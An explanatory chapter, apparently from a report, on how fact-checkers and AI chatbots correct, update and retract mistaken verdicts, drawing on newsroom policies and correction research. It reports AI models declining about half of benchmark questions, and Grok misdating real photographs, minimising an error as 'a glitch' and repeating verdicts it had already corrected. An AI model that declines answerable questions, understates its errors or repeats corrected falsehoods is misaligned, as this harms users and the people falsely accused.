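Wachter and colleagues list notices from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Bing chatbot warning that their answers may be inaccurate, and describe such notices as easy to miss. A general disclaimer may have some value as a legal defence, but it can't help anyone judge a particular answer, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike. A hedge is informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. For example, readers could learn something from the word "probably" if 30% of an assistant's answers containing it were wrong, compared with 5% of its plain answers, but not if both figures were 15%.

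Declining to answer can reduce errors, but a model can decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined more questions. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, however, declined about half of the questions. Some scoring systems reward frequent declining. A model that declined everything would have come fourth out of 36 in Jackson and colleagues' 2025 ranking, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

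Under the threshold rule, an assistant that always declines to judge does worse than one that gives verdicts only when it has good reason to be confident, because abstaining earns no credit.

*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells the user how to find reliable information. Copilot, for example, could have suggested comparing the dinner photograph with the ones Getty had published.

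## Corrections, updates and retractions

A checker that searches well and knows when to decline will still publish some false verdicts. Journalists have several ways to repair a published mistake, and the name they choose affects how much they admit. Suppose a fact-checker has rated as true a post claiming that a factory fire killed 12 people:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A visible notice that something was wrong when it appeared, with the right information | "We said 12 people died. The true figure was 10" |
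| Clarification | A visible notice explaining a statement that was accurate but easy to misread | "By 'factory' we meant the whole site, including the warehouse" |
| Update | A visible notice that facts have changed or emerged since publication, with no admission of error | "A thirteenth person died in hospital this morning" |
| Retraction | A public withdrawal of a whole item or verdict | "We withdraw our verdict, because the report we relied on was a hoax" |
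| Kill notice | A wire service's instruction to its clients to stop using an item and remove it | "Delete the fire story from all sites. No replacement will follow" |
| Silent change | An edit or deletion with no notice | The article now gives the figure as 10, and nothing on the page mentions 12 |

A silent change gives new readers the right figure, but people who read the old version never learn that it was wrong. It can also make someone who quoted the original accurately look like a liar, because nobody can find the words any more.

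It is tempting to label the correction of a mistake an "update" because the word implies that the earlier version was right at the time. The Associated Press tells its staff in *Telling the Story* that "a correction must always be labeled a correction", and bans words such as "fixes", "clarifies" and "minor edits" for factual errors. Deborah Dwyer, a newsroom consultant quoted in Scolman's *Correcting the record*, advises against the opposite mistake, calling an update a correction, because people already have a low opinion of journalists.

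### Borderline cases

Some verdicts become false after the checker gives them. Say a post claims on Monday that a minister has resigned, a checker calls it false, and the minister resigns on Tuesday. The verdict was right on Monday, so it needs an update. If the minister had already resigned in private on Sunday, the verdict was wrong from the start and needs a correction, even though the checker had no way of knowing. AP's alert about Russian missiles in Poland was a mistake of this kind.

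Dwyer points out that journalists aim to be accurate when they publish, while audiences expect accuracy when they read. Somebody who finds Monday's verdict that a minister is in office will assume on Wednesday that it still holds, even if the minister has since left. A checker may therefore have a reason to add a notice to a verdict that was correct when published, especially if people keep finding it.

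A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong source or a wrong reason, as when a Gemini model rejected a false caption because it misidentified real footage of a fire as AI-generated. The verdict can stand, but the reason needs a correction. If the faulty source was the only evidence, the checker no longer has grounds for the verdict and should retract it until it finds other evidence.

Ambiguous claims are harder. If someone posts that "crime has doubled under this mayor", a checker might look at all recorded crime, find a small rise and answer "false", when the poster meant car theft. If both readings were reasonable, the checker can issue a clarification that states which one it judged and perhaps adds a verdict on the other. But if the post came with a chart of car thefts, the checker misread it and owes the poster a correction. Calling that a "clarification" would wrongly suggest that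 the poster's wording caused the mistake.

### How newsrooms correct themselves

AP staff must alert the editors who subscribe to its service to a correction, through editor's notes and advisories, and must also make it visible to the public, for instance at the bottom of a story or in a photo caption. If an error dates from a previous day, AP asks subscribers that used the wrong information to carry the correction too. On live stories online, staff overwrite the faulty version.

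Reuters' rules are more detailed. Its fact-checking unit submitted them to the International Fact-Checking Network, in IFCN's *Criteria 6.5*, as evidence of its parent company's policy. They sort errors by how much they matter to a reader:

- Reuters marks a story "corrected" if the error changed its meaning or damaged its credibility. Nearly every wrong number qualifies, and so does a missing "not" in "not guilty".
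- It marks a story "refile" for slips that wouldn't mislead anyone, such as a typing error or, usually, a person's age.
- It withdraws, or "kills", a story that is totally wrong or too flawed to repair.

Reuters requires a line at the top of each corrected story explaining exactly what has changed. Staff may not quietly drop a faulty quotation from the next version, or issue an update in place of a correction. They give any new version of a corrected story a new number so that the correction stays on clients' screens. If the mistake came from a source, Reuters adds the word "official", but only after the source has acknowledged the mistake.

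Reuters's rules also cover alerts it sends automatically. Its handbook has a template for handling a false one, such as an alert that a central bank has raised interest rates when the bank has announced nothing. The team responsible can immediately publish an advisory naming the wrong headline, to warn clients who might be trading on the alert before an editing desk formally withdraws it.

The international wire service Agence France-Presse (AFP) promises in its code to correct errors "quickly and transparently", according to WACC's *AFP Editorial Standards and Best Practices* (2018). In a disclosure to the Journalism Trust Initiative, AFP said that only its fact-checking sites explain how the public can report errors, and that corrections on those sites appear under the article and on a separate page.

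The New York Times began printing all its corrections on page A2 in 1972, according to the Online News Association's *Corrections*. Its integrity guidelines, which the American Press Institute quotes, say that the paper "applauds the integrity of a writer who volunteers a correction". This encouragement matters because the person most likely to discover a mistake is often the one who made it, and a newsroom that punishes mistakes gives that person a reason to keep quiet.

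### Killing a photograph

A wire service has to undo a mistake in places it doesn't control. Reuters' procedure for a kill runs as follows:

1. The reporter consults a bureau chief or specialist editor and the head of the regional desk. If the problem is a picture, the global head of visuals gives final approval.
2. An editor finds the item in Reuters' publishing system and selects "withdraw". The system drafts an advisory with the item's number and the date and time it first appeared.
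3. The editor adds the reason and states whether a replacement will follow.
4. Publishing the advisory deletes the item from Reuters' desktop products at the same moment.
5. The editor emails the online desk, which withdraws every version from websites and asks online customers to remove theirs.

The best-known recent kill involved a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared in public since Christmas 2023 and had undergone abdominal surgery in January. Kensington Palace released the photograph on the morning of 10 March 2024, and the news agencies distributed it. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (2024), an AP account published by PBS, reports that people studying the picture online noticed inconsistencies, including a sleeve that didn't line up with Princess Charlotte's left hand. That evening AP, Reuters, AFP and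 Getty all withdrew it.

AP told its clients that "it appears that the source has manipulated the image" and that it would send no replacement. It also asked them to remove the picture from all platforms, including social media, according to The Hill's *News agencies retract photo of Kate, Princess of Wales*. Tobitt (2024) reported in *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo* that AFP's notice was just as firm about removal but gave the reason only as "an editorial issue". Only AP's notice gave editors a specific explanation to pass on to the public.

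Britain's PA Media waited until Monday morning to withdraw the picture. It had reported the doubts on Sunday and asked the palace to explain, but got no answer. The princess apologised on Monday, writing that she did "occasionally experiment with editing". Asking first was fair to the palace, but it left PA's clients with a suspect photograph overnight.

AP acted before it knew who had edited the picture or how much, and it never suggested that the picture was a fake. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later found only minor manipulation. An agency can withdraw an item as soon as it can no longer vouch for it, but it needs to know the right information to issue a correction. Similarly, a fact-checker can retract a verdict of "false" when the evidence no longer supports it, even if the checker can't yet say the claim is true.

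The kill came late, and the picture had almost 50 million views on X by the end of Sunday. The palace had also posted it on its own accounts, which no agency could edit. Good Morning America's *Kate Middleton photo fallout* (2024) reports that AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, called kills for manipulation very rare and admitted that AFP should not have approved the picture. AFP stopped treating the palace as a trusted source and told its staff to be more vigilant, even with sources they trusted.

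### Withdrawing without erasing

Removing a false item stops new people from believing it but also destroys the evidence of what the publisher said. In 2011, Reuters took down a column by David Cay Johnston that wrongly said News Corp. had received billions in tax refunds. Reuters posted an advisory, and links to the column led to an error page (Poynter, 2011). Johnston explained the mistake in a new column, but readers could no longer compare it with the old one.

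James Ledbetter, the editor responsible, said that Reuters would in future put a notice at the top of a false column and leave the text online. Talking Biz News quotes him calling the text "a transparent record of what occurred". He noted that for most of its history Reuters had nothing to take down, because its wire copy went to clients and not to a public website.

Leaving a falsehood online has risks too, since people may skip the notice or take a screenshot that cuts it off. A false accusation against a private person is a good reason to remove the text and leave only the notice. For most other errors, a fact-checker can keep the page at the same address, change the rating and record the change. A note might read: "Correction, 4 May: we rated this claim false on 2 May because we had misdated the video. It is from this year, and we now rate the claim true." New readers then get the right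 verdict, and anyone who saw the old one can find out why it changed.

### What the fact-checkers' codes require

The International Fact-Checking Network has five criteria for corrections. A signatory must make its corrections or complaints policy easy to find. The policy must define what it covers and explain how the signatory handles major mistakes, especially those that change a conclusion. It must also acknowledge that some complaints may deserve no response. A signatory that receives credible evidence of a mistake must correct it openly and try to ensure that people who used the original see the correction. The signatory must also tell readers that they can report violations to the network. If a media company owns the signatory, that company must have and follow an honest corrections policy.

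The European network is more specific about what a correction should contain. Article 3.3 of the EFCSN's *Code of Standards* requires members to correct every known mistake promptly, with a note in the same publication, unless the mistake is only typographical, grammatical or stylistic. If they can't edit the original, they must issue the correction in the same format and channel. New information needs an update note. Members must also explain how readers can request a correction and publish a record of their corrections, covering the previous year when they apply and the previous two years when they renew.

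Under the European code, the note must also explain how the error came about if the mistake was "substantial", which the code defines as fundamentally changing the conclusions or clearly departing from the organization's methodology. Because the definition covers method, a fact-checker that reached the right verdict but skipped its own checks would still have to explain the error to readers. The code also encourages members to review their corrections every year and look for ways to avoid repeating mistakes, but it doesn't require this.

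Individual organizations set their own detailed rules for corrections. The Croatian fact-checker Faktograf (2025) amended its ethical code to set separate procedures for corrections that change a fact-check's conclusion and those that don't.

### What a correction should admit

A correction can satisfy a rulebook and still tell readers very little. Zohar Kampf and Efrat Daskal, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a fuller standard in *Communicating Imperfection* (2014). They wanted a correction to contain four elements, which the case of MSNBC's Boston footage can illustrate:

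| Element | What it covers | In the Boston case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective marker | Words that accept responsibility or offer some compensation, such as an apology | "We were wrong, and we are sorry" |
| Offender | Who made the mistake | Grok, which xAI operates |
| Offence | What was wrong and how it happened | Grok dated new footage to 2017, apparently after relying on a draft note whose links didn't support the date |
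| Offended party | Whom the mistake harmed | MSNBC, and the protesters whom people accused of faking their numbers |

Kampf and Daskal applied the model to 1,458 corrections from Israel's *Yedioth Ahronoth*, *USA Today* and Britain's *Daily Express*. According to Poynter (2014), the newspapers usually marked corrections only with a headline such as "Corrections", which the researchers didn't count as accepting responsibility. The vast majority didn't identify who was at fault, by name or role, and few explained the cause. Most made clear what had been wrong and what was right, but between 6% and 21%, depending on the newspaper, made no sense.

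Not everyone wants corrections this full. Peggy Ackerman of NewsGuard told Scolman that a good correction gives the right information without repeating the wrong information. Kirstie Hettinga, who studies corrections, advised leaving out the source of the error because readers don't care about it. On repetition, the late New York Times standards editor Allan Siegal took the other side. Editors had once feared that repeating an error would make the damage worse, he wrote, but had learned that readers want to know how far off the story was, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *To repeat or not to repeat?*

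Siegal's view suits fact-checks better. Someone who shared a "false" verdict won't learn from "The video is from 2025" that the verdict has changed. Stating the cause also helps readers see which other verdicts to doubt. If one verdict was wrong because the checker had trusted an unapproved note, others that relied on such notes may be wrong too. A misspelt name rarely needs this much explanation.

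### How well fact-checkers follow their rules

Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined the websites of 62 members of the European network. All but one published a corrections policy, and 58 gave readers a way to request a correction. The policies were often hard to find, though, with 37 organizations placing them under headings such as "methodology" or "about us".

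Practice was less consistent. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 organizations published a total of 490 corrections, and 19 organizations (30.6%) published none. The researchers sorted a random sample of 299 corrections by type. Most (57.1%) were minor factual additions or updates that did not change the conclusion, and 21.4% dealt with typing or style. Only 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it. At that rate, about 92 of the 490 corrections would be substantial, or fewer than one per organization per year.

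The sample also shows that the labels are used loosely. Most of these "corrections" weren't corrections in the strict sense, because the code doesn't require a note for a typing error and treats new information as an update. Brautović and colleagues found no clear distinction between corrections and updates in 79% of cases. They describe these cases as corrections, but they appear to have counted organizations, since the number they give, 49, is 79% of the 62 organizations.

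The researchers assessed the notes using Kampf and Daskal's elements, but treated the marker as the place and time of the correction. The notes often left elements out. About 66% didn't identify who was responsible, 64.5% didn't mention anyone the error had affected, and 37.5% gave no cause. Fewer than half stated both the wrong and the right information. While 36.8% of corrections appeared within a day of publication, 26.1% took more than a week.

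The European code requires an explanation only for substantial mistakes, so the 37.5% doesn't measure how often the code was broken. Many of the unexplained corrections may have fixed typing errors. The study doesn't report how many of the 56 substantial corrections in the sample explained their cause, which is the figure needed to measure compliance.

### Few errors or few admissions

An organization with no corrections may be very careful or very reluctant to admit mistakes. The number it publishes depends on both:

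corrections published = errors made × share of errors admitted

One correction per 100 articles could mean that 1% of articles were wrong and the organization corrected all of them, or that 20% were wrong and it corrected one in twenty.

Correction rates differ too much between the European organizations for accuracy alone to explain. Brautović and colleagues list 231 corrections against 2,232 fact-checks for Germany's CORRECTIV, or about one in ten, and 4 against 11,563 for Portugal's Polígrafo. CORRECTIV's rate is about 300 times as high. Some of the gap may come from the records, since members have to list only their recent corrections while the count of fact-checks can go back years. But the organizations also seem to differ in which errors they notice and which they choose to announce.

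The study's appendix lists 1,555 corrections and roughly 156,000 fact-checks across all 62 organizations, or about one correction per 100 fact-checks. If 18.7% of those corrections were substantial, as in the recent sample, only about one fact-check in 500 ever had its verdict or method corrected. In the study of fact-checks that users had linked under tweets, professionals who checked the same tweet disagreed with the majority more often, about 2% of the time. Some of those disagreements are disputes rather than errors, so the comparison is only weak evidence that fact-checkers leave mistakes uncorrected.

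The evidence about newspapers is older and more direct. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, asked newspapers' sources whether the stories were accurate. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, he sent questionnaires on 3,600 articles, and roughly 70% of recipients completed them. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that he followed up on 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors. The newspapers had corrected 23 of these stories, slightly under 2%.

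One reason is that few people complain. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the error, and many considered it too minor or expected a complaint to achieve nothing. Complaining rarely helped, since sources had reported errors in 130 stories and the newspapers corrected four. Sources can be wrong about a story, and some presumably objected to things that didn't deserve a correction, so 2% isn't the share of serious errors that newspapers fixed. It is still far below what journalists believed. In surveys that Maier cites, most American newspaper editors and reporters thought that a correction "always" followed a detected error.

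After NPR adopted a policy of looking for mistakes and correcting them, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. Its journalists can't have started making more than twenty times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from finding and admitting errors that NPR would earlier have missed or ignored. A newsroom that starts taking corrections seriously will look worse if judged by its number of corrections, at least for a while.

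Fact-checkers have another reason to hesitate. As Poynter (2015) acknowledged, correcting themselves is especially embarrassing for people whose job is correcting others. The professional rules are therefore partly aspirational. Holding an assistant's operator to them would demand more than many newsrooms manage, though when a newsroom ignores a reader, the reader can at least point to the promise it broke.

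To judge a publisher's accuracy, an outsider would have to recheck a random sample of its verdicts and see how many of the false ones carry a correction notice. A count of corrections leaves out the errors that were never corrected. Brautović and colleagues counted only the corrections that organizations had disclosed, so their study measures openness rather than the number of errors. An AI company that reported no corrections would need the same check before anyone treated its record as a sign of accuracy.

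## Reaching the people who saw the error

Grok reversed its verdict on MSNBC's Boston footage within hours, but two days later Suzanne Downing still hadn't retracted her claim that the channel had aired fake video. People who had seen only a screenshot of the wrong answer had no particular reason to look for a correction. Newspapers have a similar problem, and press codes address it with a rule called *due prominence*, which requires a correction to appear where the people misled by the error are likely to see it.

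### Due prominence

IPSO, which regulates many British newspapers and magazines, says in its guidance *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) that due prominence doesn't mean equal prominence. It considers how serious the error was, where it appeared, what harm it did and what the publisher has already done about it. It usually wants the correction on the same page as the article or further forward, unless the paper has an established corrections column that readers know where to find.

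The Press and Journal, for example, offered to correct a page-three error on page five or six, where it normally ran corrections. IPSO rejected the offer because a position that varied between two pages wasn't an established column. It required the paper to print the correction on page three or earlier and post it on its homepage. When Metro's front page wrongly reported that more people were dying of illnesses at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, IPSO required a front-page reference directing readers to the full ruling on page two.

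Serious harm can justify a prominent notice even when the public never saw the mistake. A woman had asked the Halifax Courier to keep her anonymous. The paper published nothing about her, but it couldn't show that it had protected her identity, and the breach contributed to her losing her job. IPSO made the paper print the headline of its ruling on the front page. By the same reasoning, Grok's reply linking the man at the manhole to a killing would deserve a prominent correction even if few people had read it.

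The Journalism Trust Initiative, which sets standards for news outlets' procedures, has a simpler rule. An outlet should correct an error in "a similarly prominent place and manner", such as at the same web address or in a broadcast at a similar time and in a similar format. For a Grok reply, the nearest equivalent is the thread where it appeared.

But both rules work best when people return to where they saw the error, as newspaper readers may well do the next day. Someone who scrolled past an argument on X has little reason to open it again, so a correction in the same thread could satisfy the JTI's wording and still miss nearly everyone the error misled.

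### What a correction does for those who see it

Even people who read and accept a correction may go on using the wrong information in their reasoning, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Someone who reads that faulty wiring caused a factory fire, and then that the wiring was fine, might still mention wiring when asked how the owners could have prevented the fire.

An error's remaining influence after a correction seems to be small on average. A meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants estimated it at a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse when people had seen the error several times or the correction came late. These findings suggest that a quick correction from Grok itself would work better than a later one from somebody else.

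Other research is less encouraging. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky report in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* that simple retractions typically only halve how often people refer to the false information. The two figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether corrections work for misinformation about science. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 245 effects from 75 studies and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so the data were compatible with no benefit or a modest one. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that debunking failed. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend it in *Reply to*.

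The difficulty arises partly because the average combines several kinds of study. Some experiments compare corrected people with uncorrected people to measure how much the correction helped. Others compare corrected people with people who never saw the false claim to measure how much damage remains. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has criticized averaging correction studies that differ this much, and a single figure for whether corrections work probably isn't very useful.

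Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) found that people changed their beliefs by about one-third less when they learned that earlier evidence was invalid than when they got new evidence of equal weight. If Grok's verdict moves a reader from 50% to 70% confident that a video is old, withdrawing the verdict should bring the reader back to 50%, but a one-third shortfall would leave the reader at about 57%. The economists attribute the difference to the complexity of retractions, which are information about other information. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) reported that the result held across different groups of participants and experimental designs.

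This is a reason for Grok to give the right date and the evidence for it, not just to withdraw the wrong one. Swire and colleagues also found that a more detailed explanation made people's change of belief last longer.

### The cost in trust

A company that admits its mistakes may lose some of its readers' trust. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) measured both the benefits and drawbacks of corrections in an experiment with 2,862 people. Everyone saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. CBC had actually run a similar story and later retracted it.

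Participants then saw a second feed containing CBC's retraction, a third party's tweet questioning the story, both or neither, depending on their group. Without any correction, 63.3% thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. The third party's tweet lowered this to 53.2%, and CBC's retraction lowered it to 19.0%.

The researchers also measured the accuracy of people's beliefs and their trust in CBC on four-point scales. Compared with the group that saw no correction, the averages changed as follows:

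| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Third party's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, third party first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The two tweets differed in content as well as source, so they don't show that an outlet's own word counts for more than a critic's. CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", while the third party only asked why anybody had published such an unreliable source. A critic who flatly called the story false might have been more effective.

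People who saw both messages were less accurate than those who saw only the retraction. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the second message diluted the first or confused readers. This could be a problem on X, where a corrected reply may appear beside other Grok replies that still repeat the error.

Going first didn't protect CBC either, since the order of the messages made no measurable difference to trust. Trust fell most among people who trusted the media most, the audience an outlet would least like to disappoint.

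The retraction improved accuracy by 0.91 standard deviations and reduced trust by 0.12, so the public benefits overall. A company may see it differently, because it loses trust while its readers get the benefit. Some of that loss is deserved, since anyone who learns that Grok misdated a video has a reason to trust its next verdict a little less.

This was one obscure story from an outlet few Americans know well, and the researchers measured trust immediately, but related experiments had similar results. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants in total, in which political fact-checks corrected misperceptions but also made people trust the news less, especially when the false claim had suited their politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a similar loss of trust in journalists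 who debunked claims that people had found plausible. Those journalists were correcting somebody else, so part of the loss of trust may come from telling people they were wrong, whoever made the mistake. None of these experiments tested an AI assistant correcting itself.

Outside the laboratory, public correction doesn't seem to drive an audience away. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that accounts on X keep their followers' loyalty after a note appears on one of their posts. An earlier study cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that such accounts gained followers and engagement. These findings don't show that followers still trust the accounts, since people also follow accounts they enjoy arguing with, but they are somewhat reassuring for an operator worried about losing users.

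### How far corrections travel

Corrections on social media often appear after most of the error's audience has already seen it. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a May 2026 study of 237,180 cascades, each consisting of a post with a Community Note and its reposts. Notes generally reduced a post's spread once they appeared, but often came too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

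Estimates of the reduction vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites one analysis in which notes cut reposts by an average of 61%, and a more recent one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing may explain much of the difference. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 61% lowers the total by only about 12%, which could easily go undetected in a study of all engagement.

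Volunteers on X write corrections called Community Notes, but more than 90% of them are never published, according to a study described by Chopra (2025) in *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published*.

The repost studies follow what happens to a post after it gets a note. A drop in reposts means fewer new people see the error, but it doesn't show how many earlier readers came back and saw the note, which is the important number for due prominence.

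Authors are also more likely to delete a post after it gets a note, according to earlier research cited in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). Deletion keeps new readers from seeing the error there, but anyone who returns to the post finds neither the claim nor the correction.

### What X and Meta already do

A social network records who liked, reposted or answered a post, so it can write to them, whereas a newspaper usually can't identify everyone who read an article. The network can also attach a notice to the original post and show it wherever someone quotes the post.

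In January 2023, X, then called Twitter, began showing Community Notes on posts that quoted a post with a note, according to Social Media Today (2023). Social Media Today also reported that a month later X started alerting people who had replied to, liked or reposted a post that later got a note. During 2023, it reported, X extended the alerts to its most popular posts.

As of July 2026, X notified those people once a note that raters had found helpful had been visible for 24 hours, and notified the post's author after six hours, Engadget reported. The delay presumably keeps X from alerting people about a note that raters later reject, but it is long. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, so a typical alert would go out more than 31 hours after that request.

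On 8 July Musk announced that X would also send chat messages, which people may find harder to ignore than notifications. By 1 August X had launched them, using an account called @NoteUpdates, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24.

Meta runs a similar system in the United States. According to its *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, Meta notifies "some people" who reposted or commented on a post that later got a note, or who had requested one. The note also appears on reshares, and if enough contributors agree, Meta adds it to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. Similar matching could help correct screenshots of a false verdict, which a notice on the original reply wouldn't reach.

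Meta began testing the alerts in September 2025. By then, its contributors had written 15,000 notes and it had published about 900 (6%), according to BusinessGhana's *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks*.

Both companies send alerts only when volunteers agree on a note. Notes on X rarely deal with replies, and Grok's public verdicts are replies. X can therefore message people who reacted to a false verdict, but it does so when raters approve a note, not when xAI finds a mistake.

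### One false reply and 200,000 readers

Imagine that Grok wrongly tells X users that a genuine video is from 2017, and that 200,000 people see the reply before xAI discovers the error. A typical reply gets a few dozen views, so this is a rare case, but it is the kind in which reach matters most. Assume also that:

- another 50,000 people will see the reply after the correction
- 2% of the earlier readers will return to the thread
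- half of those who open the thread after the correction will notice a separate follow-up, while 90% will notice a label on the reply itself
- 3% of the earlier readers liked, reposted or answered the reply, and half of these will read a direct notice
- 40% of the other earlier readers will read a direct notice.

On these assumptions, each remedy would reach the following numbers of people:

| Remedy | Earlier readers reached (of 200,000) | Later readers reached (of 50,000) |
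|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in the thread | 2,000 | 25,000 |
| Label on the reply | 3,600 | 45,000 |
| Notice to those who liked, reposted or answered | 3,000 | 0 |
| Notice to everyone who saw the reply | 80,600 | 0 |

The percentages are invented, and small changes to them could make notices to people who reacted reach more earlier readers than the label. Notices to everyone would still reach the most unless the assumptions changed a great deal. Notices to people who reacted can't reach more than 6,000 readers, even if every recipient reads one. A label would match notices to everyone only if about 45% of earlier readers came back to the thread.

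A retraction lowered belief by about 44 percentage points in Freitag and colleagues' experiment. If it did the same here, notifying everyone would leave roughly 36,000 fewer people believing the video was old, compared with 1,300 for notifying only those who had reacted. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the participants were told to pay close attention.

The 6,000 people who reacted still matter more than their number suggests, because some of them reposted the verdict and could tell their own followers that it was wrong. Alerting only them is also much closer to what X does now. To notify everyone who saw the reply, X would need a list of their accounts, not just a count of impressions. That list would still leave out people who saw a screenshot on Facebook.

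A label and notices to everyone would together reach about half of the 250,000 readers. That would be a lot of messages for one wrong date, and people who got several a week would soon stop reading them. IPSO weighs the seriousness and consequences of an error, which makes sense here too. Interrupting 200,000 people is justified when a verdict accuses someone of a crime, but not when a population figure is slightly off.

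### Whether notices spread the falsehood

Saying that a video isn't from 2017 repeats the date, and months later a reader may remember the date and forget that it was wrong. Swire and colleagues found some support for this worry. Familiarity helps a false claim survive a correction, and people over 65 were worse at continuing to believe that a myth was false. Affirming the true fact produced a more lasting change than retracting the myth when measured after one week, but not after three.

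The effect of a correction can fade, but studies that Freitag and colleagues cite found it extremely rare for corrections to backfire by making people believe the error more strongly than if they had never seen a correction. In their own experiment, CBC's retraction reminded people of the story about the executioner, but belief in it still fell by more than two-thirds.

The objection is stronger against a broad announcement than against a direct message or a label. A direct message goes to people who have already seen the falsehood, and a label appears to people who would otherwise have read the same reply without a warning, so neither introduces the error to many new people. A public follow-up might, if it spread beyond the thread.

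Wording can reduce the remaining risk. A notice about the Boston footage could begin with the correct date: "This video is from 18 October 2025. Grok wrongly dated it to 2017. Four Boston-area stations showed similar views that day." This mentions the wrong date only once and gives readers a reason to believe the correct one. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites research in which people across the political spectrum found notes with an explanation more trustworthy than bare flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers". It also cites research which found that displaying a note on a post drew more negative and angry replies, so a private message may be kinder to someone who shared Grok's verdict in good faith.

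## Whether a chatbot can retract what it said

A correction notice needs somebody to write it and stand behind it. When people report that Grok has taken back a false verdict, though, they often mean only that Grok has posted another reply. At least four different acts get called a retraction:

| Act | Example | Who decides on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reverses itself when challenged | Grok accepts that a photograph is from Gaza after users object | Nobody at xAI |
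| The model generates an apology | Grok posts "I deeply regret" because a user asked for an apology | The user who asks |
| The operator deletes a reply | A false reply disappears from Grok's account | The operator |
| The operator states publicly what was wrong | An xAI co-founder explains that an employee changed Grok's instructions | The operator |

### When Grok reverses itself

In June 2025 President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles in response to protests. On 9 June California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of troops sleeping on the floor. The San Francisco Chronicle had published them the same day, but Grok and ChatGPT told users that the photographs came from the American evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. Tuquero (2025) searched the military image library that ChatGPT had cited and found neither picture there (*How AI chatbots falsely described photos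 Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*).

Grok's later replies were inconsistent. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* quotes a WIRED report in which a user pointed Grok to the Chronicle. Grok replied that it had checked the newspaper's claims and still maintained that the photographs were from 2021, "probably the U.S. Capitol". In a reply quoted by the news site Daily Dot, however, Grok called the images real and cited the Chronicle as confirmation. Prominent influencers shared the false accusation against Newsom. Grok eventually wrote, "If I said those pics were from Afghanistan, it was a glitch", according to TIME's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025).

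Grok starts afresh each time someone tags it and has no standing record of what it has told other people. This fits its use of "If I said" to withdraw a statement, though the wording is strange when anybody could look the statement up.

A chatbot can repeat an error after correcting it, as Grok did when it mistook a photograph from Gaza for a picture of a Yazidi girl. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) gives the times of two replies. At 2:59 a.m. on 28 July, Grok posted a correction that named the photographer and gave the right date and place. About 30 hours later, at 9:18 a.m. on 29 July, it told a user that the picture was "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq, not Gaza".

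The same thing happened a week later with a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City. Grok identified the child in the picture as a Yemeni child in 2018. AFP (2025) reported that Grok eventually acknowledged the error, then repeated it to other users the next day. Meanwhile, people publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the genuine picture, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

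One could argue that reversals like these aren't retractions:

1. Only the publisher of a verdict can retract it.
2. A publisher that retracts a verdict must take reasonable steps not to repeat it.
3. When Grok reverses itself in a reply, nothing stops it from repeating the verdict to the next user.
4. So the reversal isn't a retraction.

The first premise may exclude less than it seems to. xAI could say that it publishes everything Grok writes, so Grok's withdrawals carry the company's authority as its verdicts do. It would be unfair to hold a company to what its chatbot asserts and ignore what the chatbot takes back. But this defence also commits xAI to the replies it would rather disown. If the correction of 28 July counts as the company's statement, so does the false verdict of 29 July, and the company ended up standing by the error.

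The second premise requires only reasonable steps because newspapers, too, sometimes repeat errors they have corrected. A newspaper can mark the story in its archive and tell its reporters about the error. If one of them repeats it anyway, the newspaper has made a second mistake, but its earlier correction was still genuine.

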